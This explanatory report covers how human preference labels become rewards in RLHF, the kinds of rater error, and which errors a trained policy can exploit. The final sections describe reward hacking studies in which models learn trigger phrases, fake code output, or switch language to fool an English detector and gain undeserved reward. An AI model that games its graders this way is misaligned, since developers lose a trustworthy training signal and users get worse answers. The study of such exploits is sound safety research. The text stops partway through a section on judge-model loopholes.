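# Noise, bias, ignorance and disagreement in human preference labels, and which of them a trained model can exploit

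## How preference labels become a reward that a model is trained on

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person chose. Developers of language models collect many of these labels and use them to train a model towards the kind of answer that people choose. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Preference training is needed because a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which contain mistakes as well as knowledge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to be aware of the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. For most tasks nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which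 of two answers is better. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, points out that this is much easier than writing a good answer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of training on comparisons, in which a human overseer compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour and those comparisons replaced the reward from the environment.

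Some of these human judgements differ from what the developer wanted. Some of the differences are errors caused by random slips, systematic bias or gaps in the person's knowledge, while others reflect reasonable disagreement. How much they matter depends on how training uses the judgements.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can be frozen, and a model writes two answers. Answer A is two sentences long. Answer B gives the same advice over a full page, with headings, and adds a figure for how many months the rice will keep. A rater, a person who judges model answers for training, picks B. The developer stores the prompt, both answers and the choice.

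*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a family of models built on GPT-3. Raters first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced the starting model. Then about 40 contractors, most of them chosen through a screening test, ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same choice between two answers could therefore be right under one set of instructions and wrong under the other.

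Many developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. Lambert describes scales of five or eight steps that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but the early work that used eight steps reduced the ratings to a binary signal before training. The preferred answer is not necessarily good. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the label records only which one the rater found less bad.

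Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer fits a second model to their labels. This reward model takes a prompt and a single answer and returns a number. The standard link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of B − score of A)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If B scores 1.5 and A scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives B a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 73%.

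Training adjusts the scores to make the total loss over the labels small. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's actual choice. If 100 raters compared the two rice answers and 73 of them chose B, the best-fitting difference in reward would be log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. This difference measures how lopsided the vote was (Ouyang and colleagues call it the log odds of the choice). It measures how much better B is only if better answers win votes in proportion to their merit. A 73–27 split produces the same scores whether carelessness or a real difference in taste caused it.

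In practice a developer seldom has 100 labels for one pair, so the reward model has to generalise from many different pairs, and it learns whatever features tend to go with being chosen. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose labels were in the training data, and 69.6% of those made by held-out raters. The contractors agreed with each other in 72.6% of comparisons, so the reward models probably could not have predicted an individual rater's choices much better.

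### From a score to a trained policy

The policy is the language model that the developer wants to improve. During training, it writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. The developer also subtracts from this score a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the starting model's, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and that without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

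The policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty has an exact form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as the basis of their analysis:

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Z is the sum of the same product over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one again. The number β stands for optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers. A weak penalty means a large β. (Rafailov and colleagues use the same letter for the weight of the penalty, so their β is the inverse of this one.)

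Suppose the starting model answers the rice question in the short style of A 80% of the time and in the long style of B 20% of the time, with scores of 0.5 and 1.5 as before. The share of long answers rises to 40% at β = 1, 83% at β = 3 and 97% at β = 5. The formula does not cap this share at 73%, the proportion of raters who preferred the long answer. Under strong pressure, at β = 5, the policy gives the short answer only 3% of the time, even though more than a quarter of raters preferred it.

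The formula multiplies the starting policy's probabilities, so the result also depends heavily on them. An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero, and one that the starting model gives once in a million tries needs an advantage of about 14 in β × reward to become as likely as a common answer. The same arithmetic applies to desired and undesired behaviour. Consistent with this, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments in a simplified setting with automatically checked rewards, that success depended on whether the base model already gave the desired behaviour enough probability.

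The formula describes an ideal. Ouyang and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and Shapira and colleagues note that such algorithms approximate the ideal when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Real training runs may stop well short of that, so the formula is better for predicting which way behaviour will move than how far.

Best-of-N selection is one of two common ways to use preference labels without this training loop. The developer leaves the policy as it is, draws N answers to each prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. N has the role that β has in training. If every long answer about rice outscores every short one, picking the best of eight yields a long answer 83% of the time, about the same as training at β = 3. Unlike training, best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a long answer that leads by 0.01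 is chosen just as surely as one that leads by 1.

The other way is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the formula above for the reward. The solution expresses an answer's reward through the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the original model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels, leaving an ordinary classification loss on the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler implementation and more stable training. DPO does not in itself protect against bad labels, because it fits the policy directly to the raters' choices, including their mistakes.

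### Raters, judge models and verifiers in 2026

Human raters are now one of several sources of reward. A verifier is a program that checks an answer against something fixed, such as a test suite for code or the known result of a calculation. A judge model is a language model that grades an answer according to instructions. A reward model learns to score answers by fitting human labels, so it can inherit the raters' habits. Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction. They attribute a verifier's rewarding the wrong thing to bad specification, whereas they call a systematic bias in a learned reward a "statistical footprint" of the feedback behind it.

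Verifiers now supply much of the reward on tasks where the output can be checked. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, describes rule-based verifiers and test cases as the typical choice for tasks that are easy to verify. The chip maker NVIDIA also uses verifiers. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a software agent tries to fix a reported fault in a code repository, and it receives full reward if its patch passes the tests and none otherwise. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of training with "verifiable reward" that covers mathematics, code, search and the use of a computer terminal, as well as chat and safety.

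A test suite can't settle whether a letter of condolence is well written. For tasks like this, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference labels and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. For the rice question, the criteria might be that the answer says freezing is possible, explains how to cool the rice first, and is no longer than it needs to be. The usual way to turn a rubric into a reward, according to Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), is to score the answer on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The scorer can be a judge model, a verifier or a reward model.

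A rubric has a clear advantage over a preference label because it puts the reasons in writing, but a person or model still has to choose the criteria and weights. *JudgmentBench* observes that much of the research assumes rubrics generated from reference answers are about as informative as those written by domain experts. That assumption could easily fail in fields that depend heavily on expert knowledge.

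DeepSeek has moved far from the InstructGPT recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company dropped conventional reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself grades answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. The company says this needs only a "minimal set" of human annotations.

NVIDIA has kept more human input. It uses a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a score. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the model reads the conversation and two candidate answers, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks the two. The training data include HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preference labels, and votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For *Nemotron 3 Super*,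 NVIDIA added some newly collected human preferences. It used the resulting reward model throughout its main reinforcement learning stage and again in a separate RLHF stage at the end. Generative reward models still learn from people's choices, but *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) argues that they generalise better than traditional Bradley-Terry ones and lower the risk that the policy finds ways to score well without answering well.

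It is hard to say how typical either company is. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Developers still buy such data from specialist vendors, and his example of a small contract costs about $500,000. People are evidently still paid to judge answers on a considerable scale, but outsiders cannot tell how much their judgments shape a given model's behaviour.

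### A choice without its reason

For the rice question, the developer's file records nothing about the rater except that they chose B. They may have meant to click on A. They may favour any answer with headings, or may not have known that the figure for how long the rice keeps was wrong. Or the figure may have been right, and the rater thought the extra detail justified a page-long answer, while an equally careful colleague would have preferred two sentences. The label and its contribution to the Bradley-Terry loss are the same in every case.

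Some developers ask raters to explain their choices. *EnGRICH* (2026) combines labels that record only the outcome with a limited number of written human critiques. It uses the critiques to learn criteria, which it then applies to the labels that lack them. Such explanations are a separate kind of data, and they also need interpreting. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) used the PRISM dataset to compare what people say they value in AI answers with what they reward. The reasons people gave matched the qualities they perceived in the answers, but their general priorities showed almost no average alignment with text features that the researchers had designed to represent those priorities.

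Training uses only the raters' choices, but the harm it does depends largely on why they made them. Accidental clicks are as likely to favour a short answer as a long one. But if many raters are drawn to headings, a policy can earn more reward by putting headings on everything, without giving anyone a better answer.

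## When a rater's judgement counts as an error

Whether the rater who chose the long rice answer made a mistake depends on what the developer wanted the label to record. If the label should record which answer is more accurate, and the long answer contains a wrong figure, the label is an error. It may be correct, though, if it should record which answer this rater would rather read. A label's target standard is the standard used to judge it right or wrong, and a developer can choose from at least four.

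### Four target standards

The facts are the easiest standard to apply. If B gives a wrong figure for how long frozen rice keeps, and A is right throughout, choosing B as the more accurate answer is an error, however many raters do it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) gives the plainer example of counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document. There is one true count, so if two people disagree, at least one has miscounted. But if both rice answers are accurate, the facts alone don't determine which is better.

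A rater's judgement can count as an error because it goes against written instructions. If the developer tells raters to prefer the shortest answer that fully deals with the question, choosing a longer one is an error even if every word of it is true. Instructions make labels easy to check, but raters can follow them faithfully and still produce labels that nobody wanted. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes into categories of violence. The researchers concentrated on getting their coders to agree, and they succeeded. But the coders, correctly applying the coding scheme, put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime show *Walker Texas Ranger*, which most viewers would have found absurd.

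A developer could instead aim for the choice the rater would make after reflection, with all the relevant information. This standard respects what the rater cares about while correcting for slips and ignorance. But nobody observes the informed choice, so someone has to estimate it and overrule what the rater said. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which uses a language model to reinterpret labels that probably reflect a cognitive bias, acknowledges the risk of paternalism. It responds that the method reinterprets choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That limits the risk, but experiments on people in general can't establish that this rater was wrong to want a full page about rice.

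The relevant information may even include what the trained model will be able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a person who compares two partial routes and prefers the one that would be better for an agent that behaved optimally from then on. If the trained agent can't behave optimally, training on that preference can produce a worse agent than training on the opposite preference. A rater might similarly reward B for its storage figure, assuming the model will get such figures right. If the model can't, training on the label will encourage it to make figures up.

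The last candidate standard is the view of the people the model will affect. Kraus and Kroll argue that where end users need to agree with a model's decisions, as in detecting toxic language, developers should train and evaluate it on data that represent those users' preferences. A careful, well-informed rater can fail this standard by having unusual tastes. Someone also has to decide who counts as affected, and those people may disagree. If 60% of home cooks want the short answer and 40% the long one, a single label for either is hard to call wrong, but a dataset in which 90% of the labels favour the long one clearly misrepresents the cooks.

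Now suppose that B's figure is right, the instructions call for brevity, the rater has thought about it and wants the detail, and most users would prefer two sentences. The label for B breaks the instructions and goes against what most users want, but it matches the rater's informed preference and contradicts no fact. So a claim that some percentage of preference labels are wrong means little until its author says which standard defines an error.

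*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) questions an assumption behind all four standards, that a choice between answers is the right thing to measure. It traces the use of preferences as a substitute for values to revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what people want from what they choose. If preferences represent values poorly, a dataset could record every preference correctly and still miss much of what people care about.

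### One recorded choice, four causes

The kinds of judgement are easier to separate if we hold the standard fixed. Suppose the developer wants accuracy first and usefulness to the person asking second, and gives no credit for length itself. There are then four ways the rater could have come to choose B.

The rater may have meant to click on A. This is the typical case of **random noise**, which means label errors whose chance does not depend on any feature of the answers once their true quality is fixed. "True quality" here is quality under the target standard. The condition matters because people presumably slip more often when two answers are nearly as good as each other than when one is plainly bad, and errors of that sort can still be random. If q is the gap in quality and x is any other feature, such as which answer is longer, random noise satisfies:

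P(label is wrong | q, x) = P(label is wrong | q)

Misclicks are usually random in this sense. But if a page-long answer pushed the other answer's button off the screen, misclicks would favour long answers and would no longer be random.

The rater may instead have chosen B because a full page with headings looks thorough, even though the extra text is useless. A rater who does this regularly has a **systematic bias**, a repeatable tendency to favour a feature of answers that the target standard does not reward. A single label can't reveal this tendency. Some of a biased rater's labels will also be correct, because the longer answer is sometimes better. The bias is part of how the rater judges, and it produces an error only when it leads the rater to choose the wrong answer.

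In the third case, B's figure is wrong and the rater doesn't know it. A rater has a **knowledge gap** when they lack a fact, a skill, access to the evidence, or time, and having it would have changed the label. If the rater would still choose B after learning the correct figure, perhaps because the figure hardly matters to them, the missing fact did not cause the label and is not a knowledge gap.

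A knowledge gap is a cause of error, while random noise and systematic bias are patterns of error. Raters who can't check a storage figure may guess, which produces random noise, or they may trust whichever answer sounds more precise, which produces systematic bias. The four kinds therefore overlap, and a developer who wants to fix the labels may need to know both the cause and the pattern.

Finally, both answers may be accurate and the rater may want the detail. Someone who cooks for the whole week can use storage times, while a colleague with one leftover portion wants a yes or no. This is **reasonable disagreement**, where raters give different labels even though they have the relevant facts, judge carefully and break no instruction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses length to illustrate that a task may have no single correct preference, since one user may prefer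 a detailed answer that another finds too verbose.

Whether a rater's preference counts as bias or reasonable disagreement depends on the standard. If the developer instructs raters to favour brevity, the week-ahead cook breaks that instruction by choosing B, and the label is an error. If the developer wants to match the tastes of users who like long answers, a preference for length is not a bias.

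Vague instructions make it unclear whether a label is an error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They regard the resulting disagreement as a measurement fault rather than a difference in preferences, because the raters are answering different questions. But none of these raters has broken an instruction, so their labels count as reasonable disagreement in this report until the developer says which meaning it intends.

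Disagreement alone doesn't show that a task has no right answer. Kraus and Kroll imagine a classifier that separates evaluative religious speech from factual statements. They expect people to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual, and that a sentence calling certain religions the most peaceful is evaluative. They expect raters' backgrounds to divide them over a sentence that pities some suffering men and ends with "Bless them!" But they warn that even in subjective tasks like this one, some disagreement will come from inattention and unclear guidelines.

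### Why the choices alone cannot identify the error

These definitions assume that someone knows what the rater values. Suppose a rater picks the longer of two accurate answers 80% of the time. They may value detail and judge well, or they may value brevity and be swayed by the longer answer's headings. More labels of the same kind would make the 80% estimate more precise, but wouldn't help determine which explanation is right.

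Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a much more general version of this problem exists in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what a person values from how they behave. The argument has six steps.

1. **Behaviour has two hidden sources.** A person has values, R, and a decision procedure, p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).
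2. **Any values fit any behaviour.** For every R there is a procedure that ignores R and produces exactly the observed behaviour. A rater who always picks long answers might want short ones and have a procedure that picks long ones regardless. More data can't help, because the proof already allows the observer to know what the person would do in every situation.
3. **Some absurd pairings are about as simple as any pairing can be.** Occam's razor recommends the simplest explanation that fits, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pairing. Every pairing that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But one can build absurd pairings from the behaviour with very little extra code. In one, the person values nothing and just acts this way. In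 another, the person values acting in precisely this way, and does so.
4. **Reversing both parts also fits.** If a set of values and a procedure explain the behaviour, so do the opposite values combined with a procedure that pursues the opposite of whatever it receives. The two programs are about equally long, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.
5. **The sensible pairing is more complicated than the absurd ones.** It has to contain detailed information about human bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.
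6. **So the observer needs a normative assumption.** This is an assumption about what people plausibly value, or about what counts as reasoning well, that no observation of behaviour can supply.

Without any such assumption, a machine acting on the person's behalf could in principle cause a large loss. Whatever it does, some set of values that fits the person's behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

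The steps differ in strength. The proof that any values fit any behaviour takes two lines. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pairing has the shortest code. The claim that the sensible pairing is more complicated than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating values from mistakes.

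This support is fairly weak. Human values and biases could be extremely complicated and still form part of the shortest program that generates human behaviour. Physicists don't have a complete theory either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to the laws of physics. But the reversal in step 4 doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity is not enough on its own. The comparison with physics is also limited, because someone who only wants to predict events can use any pairing that predicts them correctly, whereas a developer needs to know which part of the rater's behaviour to serve and which to disregard.

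Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made that last point in 2015 in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considered it a wide-open problem to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, even given unlimited computing power and a table of everything the person would do after any sequence of observations. Greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine also needs a model of what counts as a mistake, which Christiano called "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

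The same holds for reward models. If raters favour padding, a reward model that predicts their choices better will also reward padding more reliably.

The Bradley-Terry formula makes the normative assumption that raters depart from what they value only through random mistakes. Under this assumption, raters who consistently favour long answers must value length. Developers who use the formula have therefore decided how to interpret the rice label, even if they didn't mean to.

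### Assumptions that make progress possible

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, and so must share normative assumptions that a machine could use too. Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and believe the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call fits both goals, though they are opposites. An observer who knew the steps of her reasoning could tell which goal she had, provided they correctly understood what each step meant. A rater's written explanation can help in the same way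 if it is interpreted correctly.

Another approach is to assume a particular bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who wrongly attributes the behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

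Mistakes can be informative with the right model of how people make them. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues infer goals even from failed plans by modelling people as planners who think a limited distance ahead and then replan. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case where bias reveals more than good judgement would. A rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so their path reveals nothing about the preference. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the reward they want, which shows which one they prefer.

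Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn the biases from data instead. They generated 8,000 demonstrations by simulated agents moving around small grids with rewards or penalties on some squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, over-confident, over-cautious or easily diverted by a nearby reward, and half the agent types also made random mistakes. The system had to infer each agent's goal. They measured how much of the best possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goal.

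Assuming that every agent planned perfectly yielded 67% on average, and assuming good planning with random slips yielded 80%. Learning the decision procedure yielded about 90% when the researchers revealed the goals behind 7,000 of the demonstrations, and 85–86% when they revealed no goals but started the system from a model of a perfect planner. Without that starting point, the result fell to roughly zero.

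We would expect that collapse from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The system could learn biases only after the researchers had given it either the assumption that the agents were close to rational or the goals of many of them. Both versions also relied on the assumption that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call strong. They were also cautious about the gains. The learned planner was a neural network that planned imperfectly, and for unbiased agents it recovered only 86–87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact model. No people took part, so the experiment supports the logic of the approach much better than its usefulness with real raters.

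In preference labelling, pairs for which the developer already knows the better answer can serve much the same purpose as the revealed goals. The developer can use them to measure how strongly a rater favours longer answers, then correct the rater's other labels accordingly. This works only if the bias is about the same on the known pairs as on the rest. A rater who ignores length when comparing two sums may still favour the longer of two pieces of advice.

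No assumption about human judgement will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong an assumption can be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate work out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred values become faulty. They extend the analysis in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where they say it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture the true relation between preferences and behaviour.

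Classifying a rater's judgement as an error requires a normative assumption, and some of these assumptions are more debatable than others. Hardly anyone would dispute that people asking about frozen rice don't want a false figure, and that is enough to classify the rater's knowledge gap as an error. Calling a rater's taste for long answers a bias requires a more debatable assumption, since some people do want long answers. The need for a normative assumption therefore matters most when distinguishing systematic bias from reasonable disagreement.

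### Raters without a settled view

In the cases so far, the rater has had some view of the two answers, even if a poorly informed one. But raters have to make a choice on the labelling form even when they have no view at all.

Political scientists know this problem from opinion surveys. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, their answers changed almost as much as if they had chosen at random. Converse inferred that many of them had no real opinion and had answered anyway. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he called such answers "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay. Critics later argued that he had severely underestimated how many people hold real opinions, since someone who has one may still express it differently from one interview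 to the next.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply the idea to preference labels, and mention one rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They don't claim that most labels are this inconsistent. Comparing two concrete answers is often easier than answering an abstract political question, and they think many raters have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect preferences to be less stable when raters judge political neutrality, harm or emotional support.

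Whether a non-attitude counts as an error again depends on the standard. If B's figure is wrong, a label for B is factually wrong even if the rater had no opinion. If the standard is the rater's own informed verdict, and information and reflection would still leave them without one, the label is neither right nor wrong. Its effect on training depends on how the rater picks. Labels picked at random behave like random noise and move the estimated scores closer together, while labels from a rater who always takes the longer answer to get the job done behave like a systematic bias.

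A rater who finds two answers equally good has a real opinion, unlike a rater who has no view, and a 50–50 split of labels represents that opinion correctly.

The psychologist Paul Slovic raised a different difficulty in *The construction of preference* (1995), which reviewed evidence that people often form their preferences while answering instead of reporting ones they already had. In a preference reversal, for example, someone picks one option in a direct choice but gives the other a higher numerical rating. Slovic asked in what sense a preference exists if two equally legitimate procedures produce opposite orderings. Simon (2008) repeats a comparison from earlier researchers, who said preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology.

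A rater who sees the two rice answers side by side may choose B because it contains more. The same rater may choose A when asked which answer they would want on their phone while cooking. They could be sincere and well informed both times. This undermines the standard of the rater's informed verdict, which assumes that reflection leads to one answer. Reflection may not settle what is rational either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments from 1974 in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

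A constructed preference can still be useful evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. They object when the choice follows features that a model should not learn from, such as answer order. By that test, a model can learn from a rater who switches to A after imagining the phone, because the rater has responded to something that matters to a cook, but it should not learn from a rater who switches because A moved to the left of the screen.

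## What makes an error exploitable

The damage from labelling errors depends on whether a policy can learn to elicit them, as well as on how many there are. A policy can learn to add headings if raters favour them, but it can't learn to elicit random misclicks. **Exploitation** occurs when training shifts the policy towards answers that gain reward from rater or grader errors without a matching gain under the target standard. A **trigger** is the feature of an answer that causes a systematic error in its favour, such as the headings on the long rice answer.

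An error is exploitable when four conditions hold:

1. The error depends on a feature of the answer.
2. The error favours answers that have the feature.
3. The policy produces the feature often enough for training to reinforce it.
4. The reward signal carries the error over to the policy's new answers.

If an error doesn't depend on the answer, the policy can't make it more likely by writing differently. If the error counts against answers with a particular feature, the policy does better by dropping that feature. Training can't reinforce a feature that never appears in the policy's answers. A mistake in an old label does no lasting harm unless the reward signal repeats it on answers the policy writes later.

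*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, similarly concludes that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Most of the controlled evidence comes from verifiers and judge models, because researchers can plant an error in them and know exactly which rewards were wrong.

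### Errors that favour a feature of the answer

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and a random 20% of wrong ones. A correct answer then gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer gets 0.2 on average, however the policy words it. Since no wrong answer has a higher expected reward than another, the policy can increase its average reward only by being right more often.

Now suppose the verifier accepts every wrong answer that contains a particular word and rejects all other wrong answers. It may make far fewer mistakes at first, but a wrong answer with that word earns as much as a correct one, and the policy can use the word more often. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* draws the same distinction for human judgements. An overseer can overcome noise by sampling enough judgements, but robustness to systematic error is a separate requirement.

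A policy can exploit a rating error only if the error depends on a feature of the answer rather than the prompt. If raters are equally lenient toward all answers about cooking, the policy can't gain from that leniency by changing how it answers a question about rice, and it can't choose which questions people ask.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by planting them in a verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers. Each model wrote four answers to each question, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the average of the four. The researchers also scored every answer with an error-free verifier that did not affect training, to track the models' true accuracy.

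Before training, the Qwen model answered about 21% of questions correctly and the OLMo model about 16%. After 500 training steps, the researchers tested both models on 500 new questions:

| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen: correct answers | OLMo: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random errors (four versions) | 82–85% | 80–90% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
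| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain programming term | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly delayed learning, but when the verifier rejected half of the OLMo model's correct answers at random, the model was still more than 13 points behind at the end of training. Accepting near misses or the polite opener led to a plateau, with accuracy improving and then stalling well below its normal level. The programming term caused a collapse that left both models far worse than before training.

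Systematically rejecting correct answers also tended to cause only a delay, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model began answering in Chinese, while the OLMo model added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models still had to get the sum right to earn any reward. The policy can't always avoid rejection, though. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, the policy gets no useful signal there.

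### Why one trigger did far more damage than another

The polite opener and the programming term earned the same undeserved reward. After the polite opener, the models mostly solved the problem correctly, but every answer with the opener earned full reward, right or wrong, so the reward soon stopped favoring correct answers. With the programming term, the models instead began writing text that looked like code, followed by an arbitrary number presented as the program's output.

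Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four is correct, it has an advantage of +1.5 and the three wrong ones have −0.5 each. The conditional advantage of a trigger is the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated with the error-free verifier:

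conditional advantage = sum of the true advantages of answers with the trigger / number of such answers

In groups like this one, the trigger's conditional advantage would be +0.5 if half the answers with it were correct, and −0.5 if all of them were wrong. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest, so a policy that learns the trigger also learns some useful behaviour.

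The researchers tested this idea with about 60 three-word phrases. They trained the OLMo model once for each phrase, using a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. The outcome depended on both the phrase's conditional advantage and how often the model used it before training. Two phrases had almost the same negative conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The model used one of them in 12.8% of its answers before training, and training on it reduced accuracy to 2%. It used the other in 5.9%, and accuracy still reached 89% after training on that phrase.

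In the first of these runs, the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering. In the second, it learned to solve the sums without the phrase. Correct answers also earned reward, and few of them contained the phrase, so training made the phrase rarer.

A low starting frequency gave less protection against phrases with a positive conditional advantage. Accuracy stalled at 72% with a phrase that initially appeared in 5.1% of the model's answers, and at 68% with one that appeared in 12.1%. Training on correct answers made these phrases more common anyway, and the undeserved reward then removed the incentive to improve.

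The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how the models would turn out. One version accepted near misses both above and below the right number. Another accepted them on only one side. The second version made fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because one-sided errors push a policy steadily towards overestimating or underestimating.

These results held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse. But the researchers chose the errors and made them unusually clean. Real graders have many overlapping faults, and a policy may learn to exploit only some of them.

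### Triggers that the policy already produces

A grader can have a glaring flaw that never affects training. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with a Qwen model that already followed instructions. The verifier would have accepted any answer that included the programming term, but this model never wrote it, so the flaw had no effect on training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in judge models. The policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

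In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their judge models checked whether an answer to a mathematics problem matched a reference answer, and most of them sometimes accepted replies that contained no answer. They studied 14 types of empty reply, including stray punctuation, a bare claim to be correct, and an introduction to reasoning that never follows.

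They predicted that the first pattern to take hold would be the one with the highest exposure:

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge model wrongly accepts it

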